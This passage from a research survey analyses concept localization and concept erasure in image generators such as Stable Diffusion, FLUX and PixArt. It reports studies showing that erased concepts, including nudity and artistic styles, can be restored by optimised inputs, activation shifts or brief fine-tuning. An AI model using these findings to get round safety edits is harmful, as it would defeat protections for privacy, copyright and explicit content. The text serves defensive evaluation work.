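where $\mu_n$ is the average strength of feature $n$, $D_c$ is a set of activations that contain concept $c$, and $D_{\neg c}$ is a set that does not. A feature that makes up 6 per cent of all activity in pictures of horses and 1 per cent elsewhere scores 0.05. The researcher keeps the top scorers. The calculation is separate for every denoising step, because a feature that marks horses in a nearly finished picture may do nothing in an early, noisy one.

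### What tracing found in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, extended causal tracing to image generators. They tested Stable Diffusion with hundreds of captions naming objects, artistic styles, colours and actions. They scored the images with CLIP, a separate network that rates how well an image fits a caption, and used human ratings to set the threshold for a successful restoration.

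In the U-Net, the denoising network, many of the 70 layers could restore a concept, and the layers differed from one kind of concept to another. The first self-attention layer, for instance, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, the only place that mattered for any of the four was the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the phrase that named the concept. Earlier work had found facts in the middle layers of language models, so that finding did not carry over to image generators.

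Knowing the single location made this model much faster to edit. Basu and colleagues wrote a formula that changes one matrix in that layer so that the encoder treats "Van Gogh" roughly as "painting". The edit took less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods of the time, and removed styles and objects about as well. The same edit did not work in any of the other eleven layers.

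In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on two newer generators, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, but found no such single place in their text encoders. They suspect that it appears only when a generator uses one CLIP text encoder by itself. SD-XL combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd uses a different type called T5.

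They therefore gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest, instead of restoring a layer in a spoiled run. Most of the network might receive "a house in the style of Van Gogh" while the chosen layers receive "a house in the style of a painting". If the style disappears, those layers control it. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style, and five were enough to control objects. Five human judges confirmed the intended change in about 93 per cent of their ratings of image pairs.

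The 2023 paper, by contrast, had concluded that cross-attention layers in the U-Net were not generally important. The results probably disagree because the tests differed. One clean layer may be unable to repair a picture when all the others still receive noise, even if that layer normally supplies the style. Researchers studying closely related models therefore reached two defensible answers about where a concept is located, depending on the test they used.

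The locations also show how far findings from one model might apply to others. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on other images, kept the same control layers as the original. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, did not keep all of them. In DeepFloyd the location changed with the prompt, so "the British Monarch" and "the President of the United States" led to different layers, and edits there worked poorly. Studying one open model may therefore help someone work on its many derivatives, but it is less likely to help with a closed model whose design is unknown.

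### Single neurons

In the 2024 paper, Basu and colleagues also studied individual neurons within layers. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one's response differed between prompts with and without a given artist's style, then switched off the highest-ranked ones while the model ran. Switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 was enough to remove the styles. Picture quality fell as they switched off more, which they attributed to neurons that also carried other visual attributes.

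Even if every neuron represented only one concept, a concept could still be spread across thousands of neurons. Removing it by editing neurons requires finding all the ones that matter, and labeling a neuron correctly does not show how many others represent the same concept.

### Diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for concepts in three generators that use a transformer in place of the U-Net: PixArt-α with 28 blocks, FLUX with 57 and SANA with 10. A block here is a group of layers that repeats through the network. Their method measures how much a word in the prompt adds to the picture in each block. For word $j$ and image patch $i$, the contribution is

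$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

The attention weight $\mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is how much the patch draws on the word in attention head $h$, and $v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o}$ is what it receives. The researchers multiply the two, add the results over the heads, and take the length of the sum. They average this length over patches, random seeds and prompts, then rank the blocks by it. A large value means only that the word contributes a lot in that block, so they test the top blocks by feeding them a neutral prompt ("a character" in place of "the Batman") and checking whether the concept vanishes.

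The study built a set of prompts for six kinds of content, including more than 1,100 artistic styles. How widely a concept was spread depended on the model, the kind of content and the concept itself. SANA concentrated concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities depended on relatively few blocks, but animals did not. Four blocks of PixArt-α were enough to remove about 80 per cent of the artists' styles, but Picasso's took six to eight and Van Gogh's around twelve.

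Some of these results are "local" only in a loose sense, since four of 28 blocks is a seventh of the total and twelve is well over a third. The ranking is also a shortcut that does not always find the best place to intervene. When Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, the best run lowered a style score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks their method chose. The exhaustive search took about 28 times as long.

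Zarei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only five blocks of PixArt-α, chosen by localization, erased artistic styles about as well as fine-tuning the entire model. It did less damage to other styles, ran 15 to 20 per cent faster and used about 30 per cent less memory. Fine-tuning nine blocks to add a new subject worked better than fine-tuning all of them. An attacker who wanted to restore a removed concept might see similar savings, which would help but would rarely determine whether they could afford the fine-tuning.

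*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives the most detailed picture so far of how a concept moves through such a model. It uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. This lets the researchers calculate how much each early feature adds to a later one and draw the result as a graph. Each graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes through the network, or about 40 minutes on one high-end H100 processor.

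The graphs for FLUX locate a concept at particular denoising steps as well as in particular parts of the network. For 20 image features, the text side's share of influence fell from 90 per cent at the first of four denoising steps to 5 per cent at the last. Interventions also showed that an edit in the right layer can fail if it comes too late. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

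A generator can also represent a single object with several groups of features. For a baseball bat on a table, Mazur and colleagues found one group that responded to the words "baseball bat" and another that responded to related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the first group often replaced the bat with something nearby, such as a ball, while suppressing the second usually left a plain wooden stick. They had to suppress both groups to remove recognisable objects from almost all the pictures, and 2 per cent still showed one. A search for features that respond to the concept's own words would have missed the second group, which is a problem for a developer who wants to be sure that an erased concept is gone.

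Even these graphs are incomplete. Each one explains a single feature rather than a whole picture. For features on the image side, the named features account for 46 per cent of the signal and error terms account for another 30 per cent.

### When finding a concept does not give control of it

The most direct test of whether locating a fact shows where to edit it comes from language models. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could already reproduce. They traced each fact through the layers, then tried to overwrite it in different layers with ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix. If locating a fact shows where to edit it, edits should work best in the layers where the tracing effect is largest.

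Edits did not succeed more often where tracing found a stronger effect. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at -0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Much of the variation between layers probably came from the final layer, because ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average in all the others tested. ROME could therefore overwrite a fact in almost any layer, even if tracing had placed it in a different one.

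Hase and colleagues looked for a stronger link between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works. Instead of inserting a falsehood, they tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to produce it from a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than about an additional 3 per cent of the variation in editing success. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to. If so, tracing shows where information flows on a normal run, which need not be where an edit can override that flow.

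This is compatible with the 2023 result on Stable Diffusion, even though the edit there worked in exactly one layer of the text encoder. Tracing found the same layer for every concept in that encoder, so nobody could check whether concepts with different locations needed different edits. The editing methods and the models also differed. The comparison rules out a general rule in either direction.

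Later work also complicated the Stable Diffusion result. Lee and colleagues applied the fast edit to nudity, which is less tied to particular words than an artist's name. On a set of prompts that tend to produce explicit images, the edit reduced the rate of such images from 24.8 to 7.1 per cent. When they instead pushed the activations in the traced layer towards random directions, the rate fell to 0.75 per cent, but the model's score for following ordinary captions dropped from 0.310 to 0.187. They think early layers hold basic parts that many concepts share, so damage there affects other concepts too. They therefore still changed only the weights of the first block, the traced location, but chose those changes by their effect on the encoder's last block, where the full meaning of a prompt comes together.

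SAEs have a similar weakness. Cassano and colleagues confirmed that SAE features detect objects well in image generators, and that the area they mark tightens around the object as the noise clears. But existing tools erase an object by multiplying its features by a negative number. When the researchers tested four such tools, between 43 and 61 per cent of the resulting pictures contained visible faults such as grey blobs, compared with 1 or 2 per cent without intervention. An AI model counted the faults, and for one of the tools human judges found far more.

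This appears to happen because the edited activations are unlike anything the generator normally produces. At a typical strength, between 19 and 28 per cent of the values fell outside the usual range in three of the four systems, and 84 per cent did in the fourth, which was built for SDXL Turbo. A feature's direction $d_n$ comes from training the SAE to rebuild ordinary activations, and that training does not ensure that activations can safely be pushed far in the opposite direction.

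Cassano and colleagues then used the features only as detectors. They replaced each patch that contained the object with a patch from elsewhere in the same picture, and the faults fell to between 8 and 23 per cent. The object disappeared slightly less often than before on two of the systems and much more often on a third. So features that detect an object well can help to remove it if another method makes the change. On SDXL Turbo, however, both methods removed the object only about 14 per cent of the time, so the new one mostly produced cleaner pictures that still contained the object.

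In the experiment, replacing only the patches marked using SAeUron's features removed the object 49 per cent of the time. Replacing their immediate neighbours as well raised this to 85 per cent. Information about the object had spread into patches where its feature was not active enough for them to be marked, and the generator could use that information to draw the object again.

Visual faults also hinder attackers. Someone who suppresses a chatbot's refusals may tolerate clumsy prose, but a picture full of grey blobs is of little use. Crude control of features may therefore be less of a threat in image generators than in text generators.

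### Memorized images

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, which can violate privacy or copyright. Two earlier methods were designed to prevent this by finding and deleting the few weights responsible for a memorized picture. They seemed to work, because prompting with the original caption no longer reproduced the picture.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) showed in *Finding DoRI* that the memorized images were still in the model after attempts to delete them. With access to the weights, they recovered 99 per cent of the images after one deletion method and 72 per cent after the other. The same test recovered almost no images that the model had not memorized, so it was not simply forcing the generator to draw whatever the researchers wanted.

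Kowalczuk and colleagues give three reasons to think that the model's memory of a picture was never local. The inputs that trigger a given picture are scattered across the space of possible text vectors, so a developer can't block them all by blocking one region. Different triggers for the same picture also produce different activations. The third reason is that the localization methods disagree about which weights hold a given picture. This disagreement alone might only mean that one method is bad, but together with the recovered pictures it suggests that each method had found only one of many routes to the picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they dropped the assumption that memory is local and fine-tuned the entire model against inputs that brought the pictures back.

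Kowalczuk and colleagues' evidence comes from a single old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it is the only one with a large public list of memorized captions. They also warn against treating removing a memorized picture and removing a concept as the same task. Removing one photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars. The result shows how a localization can look right when the only test is the prompt that produced it, but it does not show that styles or refusals are as spread out as memorized pictures.

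### How to test a claim about location

Hase and colleagues note that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the behaviour could have changed without editing that component, or whether editing another component would have worked as well. Researchers would have a better test if they wrote down what an edit should change and what it should leave unchanged before making it.

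Mazur and colleagues come close to this. One of their graphs contained a feature that was active on the word "dog" and seemed to suppress cats. According to the graph, reversing this feature alone should not put a cat into a picture of a dog, because other features also represent the dog. None of the 36 pictures produced this way contained a cat. This correct prediction of no change is valuable evidence, since almost any strong edit has some effect. Removing the dog features alone produced one cat in 36 pictures. Weakening the dog features while reversing the suppressor turned the dog into a cat in 36 per cent of pictures. People labelled the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

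Mazur and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which features to edit. FLUX tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white. They suppressed a feature for red along with three other features, and varied only how they chose those three. Each row below covers 240 pictures of objects strongly or less strongly associated with a particular colour.

| How they chose the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
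|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph did best, but its lead of about five points over simple co-activation was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, though on one prompt, for a blue strawberry, all 30 attempts lost the strawberry. The contrast rule did worst, which is a reason for caution about the method in this section that takes the least work, although here the rule picked single features rather than a direction through all of them.

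None of the six rows uses companions chosen at random, and that comparison would say most about location. A researcher could edit the located component $C$, then make equally strong edits to $m$ random components $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of the same type and size. If $\Delta$ is the measured effect, a standard calculation gives the chance of doing this well without a map:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : \Delta(R_j) \ge \Delta(C)\}}{1 + m}$$

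*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, discussed earlier, compared a set of sixteen attention heads with 24 individual heads picked at random. Five of the 24 worked as well on their own as the whole set, so $p = 6/25 = 0.24$. That is far too high to conclude that the concept is located in those sixteen heads, especially since testing sixteen heads against one favoured the set.

Random components can also be too weak a baseline. Most features in a large dictionary have nothing to do with stop signs, so a located feature could beat random ones by a wide margin even if simply counting which features are active together would have found it just as well. Comparing with random components tests whether the concept has a location at all. To test whether a computationally demanding map helps an attacker or a defender more than the simple count does, researchers also need to compare the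 two, with the same number of edits and the same limit on damage to the picture.

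## Whether erased concepts remain in image models

Developers usually test an erased generator by prompting it for the concept. If a model asked for a church draws a field instead, they count the erasure as a success. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that this is weak evidence, because a diffusion model also draws a coherent picture when given a random string of letters. The field shows only that the word "church" no longer produces a church. The model may still be able to draw one, and someone who can look inside it might then find another way to make it do so. How much of the concept is likely to survive depends on how the developer erased it.

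### Fine-tuning away from a concept

The best-known fine-tuning method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), takes its training signal from the original model. Let $p_c$ be the original network's prediction at some denoising step when the prompt names the concept $c$, and $p_\varnothing$ its prediction when the prompt is empty. The difference between them is what the word contributes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the ESD target as

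$$p^{*} = p_c - \eta\,(p_c - p_\varnothing)$$

An objective of this type then trains the weights $\theta$ to bring the edited model's prediction close to the target:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_\theta(z_t, c, t) - p^{*} \rVert_2^2$$

where $z_t$ is the partly formed image at step $t$. Suppose a prediction had only two numbers, $(5, 1)$ for "Van Gogh" and $(2, 1)$ for the empty prompt. With $\eta = 1$ the target is $(2, 1)$, so the model learns to treat the artist's name as if nobody had typed it. With $\eta = 2$ the target is $(-1, 1)$, which pushes the picture away from the style.

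The ESD-x version of ESD changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, while ESD-u changes other layers. Among other fine-tuning methods, gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, without specifying a replacement. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

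Localization can help by narrowing down which weights to change, as it did when Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned five blocks of PixArt-α. But it does not always make erasure faster or more effective. When Li and colleagues erased parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, SalUn, which first looks for the weights that matter most to the concept, changed 40 per cent of the model's parameters, while ESD changed 76 per cent. SalUn took five hours and kept parachutes out of 82 per cent of the pictures, while ESD took about three and a half hours and kept them out of 90 per cent.

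### Closed-form edits to cross-attention

Each cross-attention layer processes the text with a key matrix and a value matrix. According to *TRACE* (2025), a theoretical paper on erasure, these matrices determine how the concepts in a prompt influence the image. The keys affect how much each patch of the image draws on a word, and the values affect what information the patch receives from that word.

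Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites these matrices in a single calculation. In simplified form, it chooses the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{e \in E} \lVert W e - W_{\text{old}}\, e' \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{k \in K} \lVert W k - W_{\text{old}}\, k \rVert_2^2$$

Here $e$ is the text vector of a concept to erase, $e'$ is the vector of its replacement, and $k$ is the vector of a concept to keep. The sum over $E$ makes "Van Gogh" behave like "painting", and the sum over $K$ keeps "dog" behaving like "dog". This is a least-squares problem with a "closed-form" solution, meaning that a formula gives the answer and no training is needed. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, UCE took 1.4 seconds to erase parachutes, but only 70.5 per cent of the pictures were free of parachutes afterwards.

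Edits in this family are fast because researchers have already located the matrices that carry words into the picture. But the edits change only how the model responds to certain text vectors, and leave the layers that generate the parachute unchanged. A related method, RECE, repeatedly finds vectors that still produce the concept and edits the model's response to those as well. It kept parachutes out of 97.5 per cent of pictures and took 34 minutes.

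### Suppression during generation

SAE-based tools leave the generator's weights alone. In *SAeUron*, an SAE reads the activations at one point in the network while the picture forms, and the tool alters the features that belong to the unwanted concept. When such a feature is more active than its overall average, its strength changes from $z_i$ to

$$z_i' = \gamma\,\mu_i\, z_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

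where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength in pictures of the concept. Weaker activations pass through unchanged, which protects pictures that have nothing to do with the concept. On average the tool selects only about two features per object.

Developers of these tools mostly test them on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects with its own fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion. SAeUron removed the target style from 96.8 per cent of pictures there, and a classifier still recognised the other styles 98.7 per cent of the time. It removed target objects from only 84.2 per cent of pictures, and recognition of styles, which should not have changed, dropped to 76.8 per cent.

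Part of the difficulty is that related concepts share features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that using SAeUron to remove dogs in a cartoon style also spoiled flowers in a cartoon style. Ordinary SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, and sharing a feature between two cartoons is an efficient way to achieve that. Their tool, SAEParate, adds a penalty for each pair of samples $i$ and $j$ that show the same concept:

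$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{s_{im}/T}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the two samples' active features, and $T$ controls how sharply the penalty separates near misses from distant ones. The penalty is small when two cartoon dogs resemble each other more than either resembles the cartoon flowers. Kim and colleagues report the largest gains on these combinations of style and object.

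*SAEmnesia*, which uses a single feature for each concept, raised the average benchmark score for objects from 82.3 to 91.5 per cent. With nine objects erased at once, it blocked 92.4 per cent of the unwanted pictures, against 64 per cent for SAeUron, but its accuracy on everything that should have remained fell to 60.9 per cent.

A different remedy for sharing is to leave the shared part alone. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, first find the harmless features that shift when the unwanted ones are switched off. If $P$ projects onto the space those harmless features span and $d$ is the unwanted direction, the tool subtracts only

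$$d^{*} = (I - P)\,d$$

which is the part of $d$ at right angles to everything it wants to protect. The paper also measures what choosing the right layer is worth. On a set of risky prompts, a detector found nudity 646 times in the output of the unedited model and 5 times after intervention at the chosen layer. At two other layers it found 17 and 24. All three layers removed more than 96 per cent of the detections, so localization mattered only for the last few cases, though a safeguard has to deal with those too.

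Results from one benchmark can mislead. When Li and colleagues used SAeUron to erase Van Gogh's style from the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron also removed every unrelated object they tested. It probably scored well on the benchmark because the model and SAE used there had been prepared with the benchmark's own objects and styles. Reports of its robustness also disagree. *SAeUron* reports almost no loss under an attack that searches for adversarial prompts, while *SAEmnesia* reports that the same kind of attack cut SAeUron's success at blocking objects from 83.7 to 34.2 per cent. SAEmnesia's own success rate fell from 97.6 to 57.5 per cent.

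All these tools leave the concept in the model. Detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly, as *SAEmnesia* acknowledges. The tools therefore protect only a hosted service, as a content filter does. It is harder to determine what remains after a developer has edited the weights themselves.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues propose two ways an edit might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the concept unlikely under any input. If churches were removed this way, a prompt for "church" should still guide the model towards one, but the result should be something similar instead.

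The researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles. They used ordinary prompts and also text vectors optimised to bring the concept back. Optimising these vectors requires access to the model's weights. They also let the original model complete 10 of 50 denoising steps, then gave the unfinished picture to the erased model. Finally, they added random noise during generation and kept the best of several attempts. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

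| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text vector | Unfinished picture | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

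The seven methods perform almost identically on ordinary prompts. Their results differ more on the other tests, where the methods that suppress the concept most reliably also damage unrelated concepts most. Lu and colleagues suggest that destroying a concept distorts nearby concepts. Some of the robustness may also simply reflect a general loss of image quality, since a model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse, whatever the input.

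The pictures a model draws in place of an erased concept give some independent support for the distinction. As gradient ascent or the task vector method proceeded, the model tended to settle on a consistent replacement. With ESD, it drew a varied mixture, much like what it draws with no prompt. But avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too, so this test alone is not enough to classify a method.

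The line between destroying a concept and leaving it in the model is also unclear. STEREO appears to destroy concepts, but about a fifth of them return when the model is given an unfinished picture. A model edited with the task vector method resisted optimised inputs but could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the rest of the painting.

Most of these tests have a more basic problem, which is that they give the model information about the concept. The unfinished picture already contains a rough layout from the original model. Researchers originally developed text-vector optimisation to show generators new subjects, such as a particular person's pet, so its success does not prove that the model retained the concept. Added noise contains no such information, yet it still brought back about 30 per cent of the concepts that ESD-x had erased. This is better evidence that concepts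 survive erasure, even allowing for the choice of the best attempt.

### The SAE-Audit experiment

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for erased concepts in the models' activations. Their method, SAE-Audit, shifts the activations of a model after erasure towards those of the original model and tests whether it generates the concept again. The weights, prompt and starting noise stay the same, so any change in the image comes from the shift.

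The audit tested six methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 13 concepts, for a total of 78 combinations. For each combination, the researchers wrote contrasting pairs of prompts, such as a cat or a dog on a street. In that example, a case was eligible only if the original model drew a cat for the cat prompt but not for the dog prompt, and the erased model did not draw a cat for the cat prompt. The researchers excluded about a fifth of candidate cases because the erased model still drew the concept. Eleven combinations had too few cases left, so the rest of the audit covered the other 67.

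An SAE trained only on the original model then served as a common measuring instrument for both models. Let $\mu_i^{N}$ be how much more feature $i$ responds to "cat" than to "dog" in the original model, and $\mu_i^{E}$ the same quantity after erasure. For a feature with a positive response, the persistence is

$$R_i = \frac{\mu_i^{E}}{\mu_i^{N}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A feature whose response falls from 0.8 to 0.2 has a persistence of 0.25. The researchers took a few dozen features that had responded strongly to the concept and weakened after the edit, and built one direction from their values in the original model. They used this same direction for every test picture, and tested it on scenes that had played no part in choosing it.

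The main control moved the same numerical values onto an equal number of randomly chosen other features and applied them at the same strength. A concept counted as recovered if the real direction scored significantly higher than the control and

$$S_{\text{concept}} - S_{\text{random}} \ge 0.2$$

where $S$ is the share of pictures in which an automatic detector found the concept. The table gives these shares as percentages, with the range across erasure methods for the concept direction and the highest value for the random one.

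| Concept | Original model | Concept direction | Random direction, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100 | 81–100 | 44 |
| Truck | 100 | 34–96 | 8 |
| Fire hydrant | 100 | 18–100 | 9 |
| Cat | 100 | 10–81 | 6 |
| Nudity | 91 | 48–77 | 6 |
| Seurat | 84 | 55–94 | 14 |
| Van Gogh | 68 | 0–15 | 0 |
| Kirchner | 89 | 0–15 | 0 |
| Monet | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Stormtrooper | 100 | 31–78 | 0 |
| Spider-Man | 100 | 3–55 | 5 |
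| ASICS logo | 78 | 0–27 | 3 |
| Pikachu | 100 | 0–25 | 3 |

Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, and styles and copyrighted material in 14 of 39. Cats and fire hydrants stayed erased only with ESD-u, the only one of the six methods that did not change cross-attention. Bicycles, trucks and nudity still came back after ESD-u had erased them.

As a control, a random direction brought bicycles back in 44 per cent of pictures after one of the edits. Those pictures are arguably better evidence that the model could still draw bicycles than the pictures produced with the targeted direction, because the random direction was not built to contain bicycles.

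The zero for Monet does not show that the style was removed. The detector recognised the style in only 47 per cent of cases even with the original model, and a simpler direction, the average difference between activations, did revive Monet's brushwork. Across all styles, the simpler direction succeeded 37 per cent of the time and the SAE-based one 24 per cent. On objects, the simpler direction succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the SAE-based one 68 per cent. A failed audit therefore shows only that one kind of probe did not work, and developers can't treat it as proof that a concept has been removed.

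### How much of the recovery is real

The table probably overstates the audit's power. Shi and colleagues ran every audit in two versions, which differed in how they chose where to intervene, and the table keeps the stronger result for each combination. One version recovered 22 of the 67 combinations and the other recovered 37, but counting a success by either gives 40. The researchers also made some design decisions after seeing test results, so they call the whole set exploratory.

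They then fixed everything in advance and ran a new test on cats erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15 per cent), compared with none for the random direction. The difference is real but falls short of their own 20-point threshold, and the rate is far below the 76 per cent in the exploratory results for the same combination. Some of the drop comes from harder scenes and the lack of filtering, since the detector found a cat in only 21 of 48 pictures from the original model, but 7 is still only a third of that.

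A small test on FLUX, a newer generator, gave even weaker evidence. After the researchers erased one breed of dog, it came back in 11 of 48 pictures with the concept direction and in 8 of 48 with the random direction. These numbers are so close that they give little reason yet to think the Stable Diffusion findings extend to current designs.

Detectors also accept pictures that people would reject. Some of the pictures contained cat fur with no cat, or the shape of a stormtrooper's helmet without the armour. In four of the bicycle combinations, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and pushed out the person the prompt had asked for. Seurat's scores may be high partly because the detector responds to any field of dots. At least some of the recoveries are real, however. In one sample, again of cats erased with UCE, human judges accepted 10 of 20 pictures as showing both a cat and the requested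 scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random direction and 16 of 20 for the original model.

It is harder to tell whether those cats came from knowledge left in the erased model, because the direction comes from the original model and contains a good deal of information about cats. When the researchers applied an earlier version of it to prompts that asked for dogs, cats appeared in 29 of 40 pictures, against 3 of 40 with a random direction. The direction must have supplied the idea of a cat, since the prompts did not. In another check, switching off the chosen features without supplying the original values recovered nothing.

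The direction used in the audit is built from a few dozen features and does not specify a cat's whiskers, posture and lighting in a new scene. The later layers of the erased model have to turn it into a picture, presumably using what the model learned before the edit about cats or similar animals. This suggests that many of these edits break the connection between the word and the concept but leave much of the model's ability to draw it. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. They list a bypassed pathway and outright synthesis from the supplied information as explanations that the audit cannot distinguish.

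The features that weakened may not be the crucial ones either. In a direct comparison, choosing features by how much they weakened brought cats back in 8 of 48 pictures, while another selection rule brought them back in 21 of 48. The persistence score measures what the edit changed, which may not be the best guide to undoing it.

The audit needs the original model, and an attacker who has that model can simply prompt it for the concept. Across the 67 combinations, the detectors found the concept 89 per cent of the time with the original model and 40 per cent of the time with the better version of the audit. By the formula for counterfactual uplift, this attacker would do worse by using interpretability. The calculation could change if a developer kept the original private and released only the erased version, because somebody with access to both could pass on a recovery direction, which is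 much smaller than a model. Shi and colleagues recommend assessing such directions before anyone releases them.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing the edited model's weights with the original's can reveal which concepts the developer erased. Someone with only the original model could not learn this. This is a privacy problem if the erased concepts are people whose likenesses the developer wanted to protect.

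### Erasing located units

If edits fail because they cut only the path from the word to the concept, a developer could try to find and change the parts of the network that respond to the concept. Li and colleagues propose a method based on this idea, called CeFlune. It borrows from brain imaging, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest.

CeFlune treats each linear module of the network (a matrix multiplication with its own weights) as one unit. It records each unit's response over the denoising steps, once with a prompt such as "church" and once with an empty prompt, and averages each record over 60 random starts. If the two records rise and fall together, the unit responds similarly whether or not the prompt mentions a church. CeFlune selects the units whose records show no significant correlation. It selected 6 of the 264 units in Stable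 Diffusion 1.4 for churches and 6 for parachutes.

Only those units change during the training that follows. One part of the objective pushes the model's predictions away from the concept, much as ESD does, while preserving whatever lies at right angles to that direction. Another part acts on the selected units directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{units}} = \sum_{l \in S_c} \left(\tilde{a}_l(t, c) - a_l(t, \varnothing)\right)^2$$

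Here $\tilde{a}_l(t, c)$ is the response of unit $l$ in the edited model to the concept, and $a_l(t, \varnothing)$ is its response in the original model to an empty prompt. The sum runs over the selected set $S_c$. Making the sum small makes these units respond to "church" nearly as they originally responded to an empty prompt.

Across six concepts, CeFlune kept the target out of 96.8 per cent of pictures. Li and colleagues then ran five attacks that search for inputs to bring the concept back. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.7 per cent of the time against CeFlune, compared with 28.1 per cent against STEREO, the next best method, and 61.4 per cent against UCE. These averages understate the risk, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. The most successful of the five succeeded 45 per cent of the time against CeFlune, 60 per cent against STEREO and 91 per cent against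 UCE.

The experiment includes a comparison with random units, which many localization studies lack. When the researchers trained the same number of randomly chosen units, the concept was absent from only 67 per cent of ordinary pictures, and an attack they designed brought it back 89 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for CeFlune. Random units with a similar number of parameters gave much the same result, so the location clearly matters here. The edit matters too, because the attack still succeeded 88 per cent of the time when the researchers set the weights of the correct units to zero.

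When the researchers mapped 40 concepts, the units selected for some unrelated pairs overlapped heavily, so the located units are not always exclusive to one concept. The selection also needs a lot of averaging to become stable. With a single random start, it agreed with the final choice only about 20 per cent of the time. Side effects were usually mild, but erasing parachutes lowered the model's score for following ordinary captions from 25.8 to 19.6. The method worked less well on some other generators, keeping the target out of about 75 per cent of pictures on Stable Diffusion XL.

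The CeFlune model resisted unusual inputs but not retraining. Brief fine-tuning on Van Gogh pictures completely restored the style, while a competing method, AdvUnlearn, still kept it out of 72.5 per cent of pictures. Nobody has run SAE-Audit on CeFlune, so it is unknown whether erasing located units also protects against changes to the activations.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the concept

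All these recovery tests share a gap. They compare an erased model with the original, or a targeted intervention with a random one, but never with a model that had no chance to learn the concept. If a probe can draw a cat out of a model that has never seen one, then drawing a cat out of an erased model proves nothing about memory. The quantity to measure is

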